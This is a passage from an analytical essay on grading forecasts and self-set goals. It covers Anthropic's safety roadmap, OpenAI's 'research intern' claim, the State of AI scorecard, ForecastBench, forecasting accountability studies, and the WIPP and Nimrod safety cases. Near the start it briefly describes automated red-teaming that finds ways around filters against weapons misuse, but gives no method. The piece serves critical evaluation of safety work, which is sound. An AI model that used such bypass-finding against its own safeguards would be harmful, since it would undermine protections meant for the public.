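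The policy goal was to publish proposals for managing AI risks worldwide by 1 July. On 8 July, Anthropic wrote that it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil this goal. The entry doesn't give the framework's publication date, so Anthropic may have met the goal on time and logged it late, or met it up to a week late.

### The goal with a stated comparison

The clearest success was in *red-teaming*, or attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic pays outsiders a "bug bounty" for finding ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological and chemical weapons. It aimed to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 that could match or exceed everything those outsiders found combined. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but declared the goal met on 6 October, almost three months early.

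The company compared its automated system with the best human submission on eight questions, each tried against three generations of filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. The 24 results are not independent, because a question that suits the system may suit it against all three generations. But even if they count as only eight independent results, an evenly matched system would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning all eight.

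The comparison doesn't quite match the goal. Hundreds of participants together can find more kinds of weakness than the system does, even if its submission on a question is stronger than the best of theirs. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial in aggregate, but it didn't explain in the log how it reached this conclusion. It plans to publish a longer account. Still, this was the only goal for which Anthropic reported a numerical comparison with a rival method, and readers can at least debate whether the comparison was fair.

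### The goal that was retired

The alignment goal, due on 1 October, concerned Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. The company promised to keep the public version up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and assess its models' behaviour, including by examining their internal workings. It also promised to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that the models were aligned.

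In July, Anthropic reworded one part of this goal and called the change a clarification. Originally, it had 90 days from a relevant internal update to publish the new version of the constitution. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the update. If the company changed the text on 1 March and deployed the model on 1 July, its deadline would move from 30 May to 29 September. The change made the goal easier to meet, though there may be good reasons not to publish a text before deploying a model trained on it.

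Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, 18 days after the deadline. It reported that it had kept the constitution up to date and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, now included evidence from methods for looking inside models. It had stopped routinely checking training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. It said it had not tested its alignment arguments as extensively as it had intended, and that it was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective.

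If a check finds nothing, the data may be clean or the check may be weak. Anthropic could find out which is true by planting examples that contradict the constitution and counting how many the check catches. If it catches nearly all of them, stopping the routine checks was reasonable.

### Two counts

By 19 October, Anthropic had closed seven goals, counting the two security projects separately. The lenient count below uses the company's verdict on each. In the strict count, a goal is met only if it was completed as originally worded and its logged completion date is no later than the original deadline.

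| Goal | Original deadline | What happened | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, no further goal | Yes | Yes |
| Begin security projects | 1 April 2026 | Logged as met on 2 April | Yes | No |
| Study of extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Postponed, then "broadly" achieved | Yes | No |
| Policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Logged as met on 8 July | Yes | No |
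| Provable inference | 30 September 2026 | Met after rewording | Yes | No |
| Alignment with the constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded, then retired | No | No |
| Automated red-teaming | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | | **6 of 7** | **2 of 7** |

The strict count excludes two goals that Anthropic logged as met a day and a week after their deadlines, which is harsh. Allowing a week's grace raises the count to four of seven, which is probably the fairest short summary. The other three are a study that was late and partly done, a prototype whose description changed, and a retired goal.

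These fractions are a poor measure of how ambitious the company was. Writing a report and starting some projects, both of which Anthropic had been "highly confident" of doing, count for as much as the research on red-teaming. The fractions also have no baseline, because nobody has graded a set of comparable roadmaps in the same way.

Anthropic promised to try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". In its explanations, Anthropic cites other priorities, clearer wording and checks that turned out to be unnecessary, but never an inability to do the work. But a company that chooses to move its staff to other work also leaves itself unable to finish on time, so an outsider can rarely tell whether Anthropic kept its promise.

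### From finished tasks to lower risk

Three of the goals that Anthropic met required a document or a decision, and two required prototypes. The red-teaming goal came closest to measuring an improvement in safety, but the improvement was in the company's ability to find weaknesses. The risk falls only if the company then fixes them and attackers don't find others.

Better safeguards may not reduce total harm. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 95% of them, so five succeed. A year later, the safeguards stop 98%, but the new model is so useful to attackers that they make 300 attempts, and six succeed. The company has met its goal and improved its safeguards, yet harm has increased. To check for this, a grader would need to know how many attacks there are, how often they succeed and how much damage they can do.

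Finishing a list of tasks does little to establish that a company's security and alignment are adequate, as Anthropic's later decision shows. On 30 November, six weeks after Anthropic closed the security projects and retired the alignment goal, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training the next model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment, and that more than 100 technical employees would move to other projects, including alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

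This is consistent with the October verdicts, since the security projects were early experiments and Anthropic's main security goal isn't due until July 2027. But someone who had read six successes out of seven as a sign that the company was ready for a more powerful model would have disagreed with its chief executive. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". A grader would want to know what level of progress would satisfy him.

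### Goals still open

As of late November 2026, the latest entries in Anthropic's log were from 19 October. Five goals were pending, and for most of them a grader should decide before the deadline what will count as meeting the goal.

| Deadline | Goal | What to decide beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | A policy proposal on embedding outside evaluators in AI companies | Which topics it must cover, and whether an essay is enough |
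| 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates attacks with little or no human help | How much help is "minimal", and who judges whether an investigation was effective |
| 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for problems | Which activities are critical |
| 15 January 2027 | Policy proposals on the pace of AI development | Little, since publishing a reason for having no proposal also counts |
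| 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | Which list, and what share of it |

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation on embedded evaluators and the pace of AI. Anthropic could say that this essay fulfils one or both policy goals, as it did with its framework in July. In the roadmap, Anthropic promises a proposal on how governments can support the evaluators' access, including who funds them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. A grader can check whether the essay, or anything else Anthropic publishes by 15 December, covers those topics.

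Testers could use planted cases to check the two goals due on 1 January. They could stage some attacks and some harmless but unusual activity, then measure how many attacks the system finds and how often it wrongly flags an innocent user. They could do the same with the records of AI development. Detection rates would not measure the risk itself, but they would be much more informative than an announcement that the system exists.

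A grader should also check whether each deadline falls before the danger it is meant to guard against. Anthropic thinks it plausible that from early 2027 its AI could fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those that develop AI. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but its broadest security goal isn't due until July, so it could meet that deadline and still be too late.

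### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has graded itself on a different kind of goal, about what its AI can do. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, transcribed as *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was planning for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Chief executive Sam Altman warned that the company might be totally wrong and had "set goals and missed them miserably before".

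On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It chose the definition, made the measurements and gave the verdict.

| Date | What OpenAI meant by an intern |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "quite capable" system that can "meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by using a significant amount of computing power |
| March 2026 | A system to which one can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days |
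| September 2026 | A system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of them long enough to occupy a skilled researcher for several days |

The original target described an effect on researchers, while the later definitions describe what the system can do. Pachocki had already given the new criterion in the March interview that The Decoder reported, so the company did not invent it at the last minute. But "well-defined" and "under human direction" make the final version easier to meet, even if most people would expect an intern to need direction.

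The evidence in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is detailed but doesn't settle whether the system meets the definition. *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rates on tasks from researchers generally rose, as scored by an AI classifier. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with working under direction, but the definition also includes tasks of a few days. Judging the claim requires the success rate for those longer tasks, the number of interventions and a pass mark chosen beforehand.

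OpenAI's most quoted figure is that its research organisation used "3.1 agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August. The company added up how long its AI agents had run and divided by eight hours. At this ratio, agents run for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a researcher works. One agent running for 24 hours counts as three workdays, even if it spends the night watching a training run or pursuing a mistake.

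The figure therefore measures time spent, not work accomplished. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) opens by treating it as more than three days of research output for each day of human work, which doesn't follow. If OpenAI released agents that did the same work in half the time, the figure would halve even though the output stayed the same.

OpenAI warns that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as such measures. It says its researchers run more experiments than before but also have much more computing power. It concludes that the findings fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Accelerating research was the original goal, but an impression is weak evidence that it has been met. Programmers in METR's trial, described earlier, took longer with AI tools than without them. Those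 tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial's design would still work. OpenAI could randomly decide which research tasks its staff may do with agents, then compare how long the tasks take and how good the results are.

### A test for March 2028

The wording of OpenAI's second goal has also varied. In the livestream, Pachocki described a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI may do "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with people. In September, OpenAI again promised an automated AI researcher, one that can work under human supervision.

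The June version is loose enough that OpenAI may already have met it. In August 2026, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, so agents accounted for about 76% (3.1/4.1) of all working time. For the June version to be a real test, OpenAI would have to define the "fraction" beforehand as something like the share of accepted research results that AI produced without help.

The livestream version allows a better test. Before March 2028, people outside OpenAI could choose 20 unsolved research projects, each large enough to occupy a skilled team for several months. The AI system and a human team would work on each project with the same computing budget, and an observer would record every time a person helped the system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which came from the AI. The system might pass if its work was at least as good as the human team's on half the projects,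 with no help after the initial instructions.

Such a test would be expensive, and it could detect only a large difference. A system exactly as good as the human teams would outperform them on between 6 and 14 of the 20 projects about 96% of the time. OpenAI could save money by using projects its teams would do anyway, provided outsiders chose which ones to include.

A pass would still provide no evidence about safety. OpenAI hopes an automated researcher will help solve alignment, but would have to show this separately, for example by including alignment problems among the projects and reporting those results on their own.

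### How far to trust self-grading

An older OpenAI goal shows what can happen without a public log. In July 2023, OpenAI set out to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the "superalignment" team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products.

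The four years end in July 2027, so the goal's deadline has not passed. But in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach AI that fully automates its own improvement and remains aligned. Kahn quotes Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The public learned what had happened to the team mostly from departures and news reports. Anthropic, by contrast, has a log entry for the alignment goal it retired, with reasons that critics can dispute.

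Public goals may also focus effort, as Anthropic hopes. It finished four of its seven closed goals within about three days of a deadline, though one of those deadlines had been postponed. This is what we would expect if deadlines make people work harder, but also if a company tends to declare work finished when the deadline arrives. Anthropic shares the full roadmap with its full-time employees, so people who know better might notice a false claim of success.

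These benefits don't remove the conflict of interest. The company that writes the roadmap chooses goals it expects to reach, decides which evidence to publish and judges whether it met the goals. Anthropic also redacts parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers. That is a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders with less to check. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company calls the roadmap's goals "public goals" rather than commitments, and that it judges the quality of its own arguments.

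Likelihood ratios can show how much a self-graded result should change a reader's mind. Suppose a company reports success for 95% of the goals it has met and for 50% of those it hasn't. It is then only 1.9 times as likely to report success when it has met a goal as when it hasn't (0.95/0.50). It is 10 times as likely to admit falling short when it has missed a goal as when it has met one (0.50/0.05). The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's admission about its alignment arguments deserves more weight than a statement that it broadly achieved a goal. Its red-teaming claim also deserves more weight than a verdict alone, because Anthropic set the test in February and published a result that outsiders could try to reproduce.

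## Keeping records that allow a later check

Outsiders could grade Anthropic's roadmap largely because the company kept a dated log of its changes. A forecast for 2045 needs a fuller record because its authors may have retired or died by then, and the grader may be unable to ask them what they meant.

### A specimen record

In this invented example, an electricity regulator has to decide whether to prepare for a second power line to the capital, and its forecasters estimate how much electricity data centres will use.

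| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | 14 of the 40 forecasts the team made this year |
| Wording | In the calendar year 2045, data centres will use at least 20% of all electricity consumed in the country |
| Date made | 5 December 2026 |
| Date of grading | 1 December 2046 |
| Probability | 35% (40% if the regulator builds the line, 25% if it doesn't) |
| Baseline | 25%, from extending the 2015–2025 trend and allowing for its past errors |
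| Main source | The statistics office's yearly table of electricity use, as first published |
| Fallback source | The grid operator's meter readings. If neither source exists, the grader annuls the forecast and publishes the reason |
| Assumptions | No law limits data centres' access to the grid. The forecast counts even if this proves wrong |
| Reasons | Applications for new connections have doubled since 2023, but a third of past applicants never built anything |
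| Early indicator | A share of at least 12% in 2030 (40% likely). If this happens, the team expects to raise its forecast to 62%; if not, to lower it to 17% |
| Decision | The regulator will buy land for the line now. If the forecast had been below 20%, it would have waited |
| Grader | The national audit office, or the academy of sciences if that office no longer exists |
| Copies | The national library and a public web archive |
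| Revisions | 3 March 2029: raised from 35% to 45% because fewer applicants are dropping out |

A grader needs the wording, dates, probability and baseline to score the forecast. The number in the first row stops the team from publishing only its successes, because readers will know there were 39 other forecasts.

"As first published" matters because agencies revise their figures. If the statistics office first reports 20.1% and later corrects it to 19.8%, a grader without that instruction could use either figure. The fallback source matters because the table may not exist in 2046. If each source has a 30% chance of disappearing by then, independently of the other, the chance of losing both is 9%. A fallback that copies its numbers from the main source would add almost no protection.

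Forecasters can blame a failed assumption when a forecast turns out wrong. These forecasters have agreed that their forecast counts even if a new law limits data centres, so they had to allow for that possibility in their 35%. They could instead have made the forecast conditional on no such law passing, and the grader would annul it if one did. Either choice is reasonable if they make it beforehand.

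In 2031, someone can use the early indicator to check the team's thinking, and the team has committed to how it will react. The three numbers are consistent, since 0.4 × 62% + 0.6 × 17% = 35%.

Recording the decision lets a later reader see how accurate the forecast needed to be. If the right probability was 50%, the regulator would have bought the land anyway, but if it was 10%, the regulator bought too early. The new line could also attract data centres, so building it might partly cause a "yes" in 2045. The team therefore gives one probability for a "yes" if the line is built and another if it isn't.

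A revision should never replace the original forecast. Suppose the team raises its forecast to 95% in the final year and the share does pass 20%. The squared gap is 0.0025 for the last forecast but 0.42 for the first. The grader should report both with their lead times, because only the first tests how well the team forecasts 19 years ahead.

### Proving that nobody altered the record

The simplest protection against silent edits is a copy that the author doesn't control. A public web archive saves a page with the date, and anyone can compare the saved page with the current one. Archives sometimes lose pages or remove them at the owner's request, so keeping copies in two places is safer.

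Some authors can't publish a record yet, perhaps because it contains commercial secrets. They can publish its *cryptographic hash* instead, a short code that a standard program calculates from the file. With the common SHA-256 method, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same code.

1. The author saves the finished record as a file and calculates its hash.
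2. She publishes the hash somewhere dated that she cannot change later, such as a newspaper.
3. She keeps several exact copies of the file, since even converting it to a new format would change the hash.
4. When the forecast comes due, she releases the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

A match proves that the file existed in exactly that form when the newspaper appeared. But if the record is short, a reader might guess its contents. Someone who knows everything except the probability could hash the record with each whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The author can prevent this by adding a line of random characters to the file.

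A hash method can also fail before a 25-year forecast comes due. SHA-1 dates from 1995, and 22 years later, in 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The keeper of a long-range record should therefore publish a new hash from a stronger method before the old one fails.

A hash can't prevent selective publication, because an author could publish the hashes of eight files, one for each combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions, and later release only the file that turned out to be right. Putting all of an author's forecasts in one file removes this temptation.

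### The State of AI scorecard

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial success counts as half a hit. The counting method matters more for the 2025 predictions, because 5 of the 10 were partial successes, compared with 8 of the previous 59. The 2025 hit rate is 20% or 45%, depending on the method.

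State of AI Report grades its own predictions, but *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can dispute it. One prediction from 2021 was that small image-recognition models would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The report counted this as a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth as many. By the report's own definition, approaching a threshold without crossing it should count only as a partial success.

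They also say they never edit the original wording. But in 2024 they broadened a 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip maker to "acquires or builds", and then graded it a hit. They disclose the change on the scorecard, and few readers would have noticed it otherwise. Regrading these two hits as partial successes would lower the hit rate from 48% to 45%.

Some verdicts came too early or followed no clear rule. Before anyone had voted, the authors gave a partial success to a prediction that opposition to data centres would sway the November 2026 American elections. They also gave a partial success to a prediction that regulators would investigate a media company over AI misuse in the 2024 election, commenting "Not yet, but there's still time". But they counted a prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model as a miss, with the similar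 comment "let's give it another year". A written rule for events that have not happened by the time of scoring would have settled all three.

The largest gap in the scorecard is that the predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration. If their average probability had been 48%, 33 hits out of 69 would match expectations. If it had been 70%, the same result would show clear overconfidence, since it would be about four standard deviations below expectation if the predictions were independent.

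The scorecard also has no baseline to show how hard the predictions were. The authors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions concern unusual events. The one outside estimate comes from Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), where 31 forecasters expected the authors to judge about four of that year's eight predictions true. The authors judged five true. That year's predictions, at least, seem to have been about as hard to call as eight coin flips, although the forecasters may have allowed for lenient grading.

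The predictions also still vary in how precisely they are worded. One of the nine for 2027 is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which a grader can check in the companies' rulebooks. Another is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI.

### Forecasts stored for up to ten years

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public test of forecasting by AI systems, avoids several of these problems. The organisers release 1,000 questions every two weeks. Many come from regularly updated datasets and follow a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. A program checks the latest data every night and scores the forecasts that have come due.

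The eight forecasts differ only in their dates, so comparing their scores will show how accuracy falls with lead time. The organisers also store a baseline value with each question, such as the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, and publish everyone's forecasts. If an AI system skips a question, the program fills in 50% for a dataset question or the crowd's forecast for a market question, so AI systems gain nothing by skipping hard questions.

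This design let an outsider repeat the scoring. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 forecasters on the market questions in August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the market price the organisers gave them, and none clearly beat it.

Even a well-kept baseline becomes outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compared new AI systems with human forecasters who had last answered questions in 2024. The institute had to estimate how the humans would have done on the newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time.

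The longest forecasts in ForecastBench run ten years, and the first of them come due in 2034. But when the project began, its funding was secure until at least mid-2027. Because the forecasts are published, someone else could grade them if the project ends, as long as the datasets continue.

The data needed to check a forecast can be missing even when the forecast comes due within a few months. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI to write 1,499 questions that would come due within about three months, and hired an expert to check 100 of them afterwards. The expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. In two cases the named source had never published the figure, which a check on the day the question was written would have revealed. In the third, a US government shutdown had stopped the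 data collection, and only a fallback source could have helped. Metaculus, where people write the questions, annuls about 8% of them.

### Whether a good written process is evidence of accuracy

The "reasons" row is the only part of the specimen record that readers can judge straight away, so they may take good reasons as a sign of an accurate forecast. Relevant experiments on *accountability* compare people who expect others to judge how they reached an answer with people who expect others to judge only whether it was right.

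*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest study. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to three groups in a ten-month forecasting tournament that began in August 2014 and had up to 137 questions on world politics. Everyone first took the same 90-minute course in forecasting methods. The researchers judged one group on accuracy, one on process and one on both equally.

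The process score was designed to measure good practice. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating often and linking to evidence. The other half came from an average of about eleven fellow forecasters, who rated each written explanation without seeing the probability it supported.

| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
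|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Accuracy | 0.277 |

(This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, so always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.)

Judging people on accuracy produced better forecasts than judging them on process, and the gap grew during the year. The gap was smaller among individuals, at 0.018, and only just statistically significant. Another group, who weren't judged on anything, did much worse, at 0.411, but the researchers had not assigned people to it at random.

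In all three groups, people who reported using the recommended methods more often also made better forecasts. But rewarding good process produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy. The people rewarded for process could hardly have been padding their work to win points, because the researchers had not told them exactly which habits counted. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who must follow standard practice experiment less and so learn less from their mistakes.

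The process group was better at persuading others. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from this group, compared with 9.9% for the group judged on both and 8.2% for the accuracy group. These changes moved forecasts in the right direction 85% of the time, but each change helped by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from. So finding one team's reasons more convincing than another's does not show that its forecasts are more accurate.

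Other experiments had mixed results. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on simple tasks, where each clue adds separately to the answer, but not on more complex ones. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found no effect on either kind of task. In its first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were, and those who had to justify some of their answers were no more or less accurate than the rest. Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment* that this field has almost no independent replications.

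*Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that attention to process could mislead people by making their estimates depend on the units used. In one experiment, 82 business professionals in China estimated a company's profit. Those who expected to be judged on their written account of the process gave an average of $2.17 million when the company's figures were in dollars, but $2.02 million when the same figures were in millions of dollars. Those who had to explain how their estimate served the firm's goals showed no clear difference. This is weak evidence because each condition had only about 20 people, and a second experiment with 391 people gave a borderline result. Neither experiment included people who were judged on accuracy.

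None of these studies tested forecasts decades ahead, and the advantage of judging forecasters on accuracy may not carry over to such long forecasts. The accuracy group in the tournament received new scores about three times a month, while the regulator's forecasters would wait until 2046 for theirs. Chang and colleagues think their results are most relevant to forecasts one to two years ahead. Chang's 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, found that accountability generally did not help on tasks where chance plays a large part, and sometimes made performance worse.

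A team that makes long-range forecasts could use the combined approach by recording its reasons and also answering shorter-term questions on the same subject, which someone else scores once the outcomes are known. In the tournament, judging people on both process and accuracy produced about 60% of the improvement that came from judging them on accuracy alone, and their explanations were almost as persuasive as the process group's.

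## Approving long-term projects on documents: nuclear waste and aircraft safety

Some projects will outlast everyone who approves them, so regulators have to judge them on a written argument. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Their use has since spread to aircraft, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

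### Ten thousand years in salt

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico holds clothing, tools and equipment contaminated with plutonium and similar elements during the production of American nuclear weapons. It lies 2,150 feet underground in a layer of salt 2,000 feet thick, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2022). The Department of Energy runs the site, and the EPA decides whether it meets the disposal rules. The EPA first certified it in 1998, and the first waste arrived in March 1999.

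The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires "a reasonable expectation" that radioactive releases will stay within limits for 10,000 years after disposal. In the text FindLaw reproduces, the chance of exceeding the permitted quantities must be below 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times those quantities must be below 1 in 1,000. The rule doesn't require complete assurance, because substantial uncertainty is inevitable over such a long period. EPA notes that these standards do not apply to the proposed repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which has its own rule covering up to a million years.

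Nobody can check such limits against outcomes. By the rule of three, confirming the 1-in-1,000 limit with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 similar repositories, each watched for 10,000 years without a large release. WIPP's 10,000 years begin only after the last waste has gone in, so none of that period has been observed yet.

The Department of Energy relies instead on a *performance assessment*, which works roughly as follows.

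1. Analysts list the processes and events that could release waste, such as water dissolving it or someone drilling into it.
2. They give each uncertain quantity a range of values instead of a single number.
3. A computer model combines values from these ranges into many possible futures and calculates the release in each. It divides the release of each radioactive substance by the limit for that substance and adds up the results, so a total of 1 means that the release is exactly at the limit.
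4. The analysts work out how likely the total is to exceed 1, and how likely it is to exceed 10.

With 10,000 equally likely futures, the rule would allow fewer than 1,000 to exceed the limit and fewer than 10 to exceed ten times the limit. Running more futures doesn't help if they all share a mistaken assumption, so analysts also change the assumptions and see how much the result changes. EPA's 2022 decision lists such tests for how often people plug old boreholes and for how much plutonium and similar elements dissolve, as well as a test that changed several assumptions about rock and chemistry together. Chemists can measure how much plutonium dissolves in brine, but the case has to rely on a convention for how people will drill in New Mexico in the year 7000, because nobody can measure that.

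The rules also limit the assumptions an applicant may use in its favor. CustomsMobile's *Assurance requirements* reprints a section under which a performance assessment may not count on guards, fences or other active controls for more than 100 years after disposal. Nobody therefore has to predict whether a government agency will still exist in 500 years, which would be one of the hardest forecasts in the argument.

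Old geological sites are the nearest thing to a long-range outcome. At Oklo in Gabon, a rich uranium deposit sustained natural nuclear reactions about two billion years ago. *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (2014) reports that the uranium and most of the rare-earth elements that the reactions produced have hardly moved since. The paper concludes that it is "not unrealistic" to hope for similar success in a well-chosen repository. But geologists could study Oklo because it had stayed in place, and a deposit that had washed away would have left little to find. Oklo therefore shows that rock can hold such waste for a very long time, but not how often it does. Waste from modern reactors is also more complicated, and Oklo's rock isn't salt.

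Congress requires the EPA to recertify WIPP every five years while it operates, and the EPA can modify, suspend or revoke the certification. For the 2022 recertification, the EPA used public comments and its own technical analyses as well as the department's documents. In practice, the intervals are longer than five years. The department applied in March 2019, and the EPA took more than three years to decide. According to the EPA, since August 2023 the department may wait to apply until five years after the EPA last declared an application complete.

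### What the 2014 release contradicted

In February 2014, a drum of waste reacted underground and released radioactive material. Investigators found that the people who packed it had soaked up liquids with an organic material incompatible with the waste, when they should have used an inorganic one. Tests showed low-level exposure in 21 workers. East Idaho News' *Federal Investigators Issue Report on Radiation Leak at US Waste Dump* quotes the investigators as partly blaming a "failure to fully understand, characterize, and control the radiological hazard". The investigators also blamed poor maintenance and management.

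EPA nevertheless concluded that the release posed no public health concern and that WIPP still complied with its regulations. The two findings are compatible because they concern different claims.

| Claim | What the release showed |
|---|---|
| Waste containers hold only materials that are safe together | False for at least one container |
| The operator understands and controls the hazard to its workers | False |
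| Operating the site will not endanger the public | Consistent with the EPA's finding, for this one accident |
| Records of the waste, which the long-term model uses, are accurate | False for at least one container, with an unknown effect on the total |
| The sealed salt will contain the waste for 10,000 years | Untested |
| The assumptions about future drilling and dissolved plutonium are sound | Untested |

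In its application that year, the Department of Energy again found that the repository met the 10,000-year limits. The assessment covers the period after closure and considers daily operations only if they could alter the repository's later state, so the department wasn't being evasive. But anyone who took "certified for 10,000 years" to mean that the site was safe to work in would have been badly misled.

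The accident at WIPP did not refute the long-term case. But the organisation that produced that case also produced the records, and its carelessness with the records is a reason to check the case, mainly inputs such as the waste inventory. It gives little reason to doubt the case's account of how salt behaves, which outsiders can measure for themselves.

The accident forced the department to reopen part of the long-term case. The department suspended disposal for nearly three years and lost some of its underground space, so in March 2024 it asked to use two replacement areas, Panels 11 and 12. EPA (2025) approved them after making its own adjustments to the calculation and finding that average releases would still be below the limits.

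### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces its executive summary. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct, in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

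Regulations introduced in September 2002 required military aircraft to have a safety case. Work on the Nimrod's safety case lasted from 2001 to 2005 and involved three organisations. The last column below lists questions that each organisation should have asked, based on the review's criticisms.

| Organisation | What it did | Question it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many | What happens if fuel reaches this duct? |
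| The Ministry of Defence's project team | Put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable" | How many hazards are still open, and why? |
| QinetiQ, the independent adviser | Approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports | What evidence shows that each risk is under control? |

The safety case listed the duct as Hazard H73, though people often say it missed it. BAE had not assessed the hazard properly and had left it both "open" and "unclassified". Anyone who had asked for a list of the unfinished items could have found it.

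Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the ministry received and signed off the supposedly complete case during a PowerPoint presentation. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in writing the case, and few knew it existed. The aircraft had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to treat the leaks as normal. In November 2004, while the case was still unfinished, a duct of the same type ruptured on another Nimrod. According to the review, this should have been a "wake up call".

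Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they did not take the new safety case seriously. But many of those flights took place before the 1989 refuelling modification, and the aircraft was now older and more heavily used, so its record partly reflected a different risk. A safety case is most useful when the system or its use has changed in this way.

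The review concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. This causal claim is unusually plausible because the danger was visible and already on the list. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems that are easier to certify, argues instead that the safety case drew attention away from a simple requirement that fuel and a source of ignition must not meet outside the combustion chamber. If so, the remedy was mainly a design rule that needed very little documentation, rather than a better safety case.

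### What the review recommended

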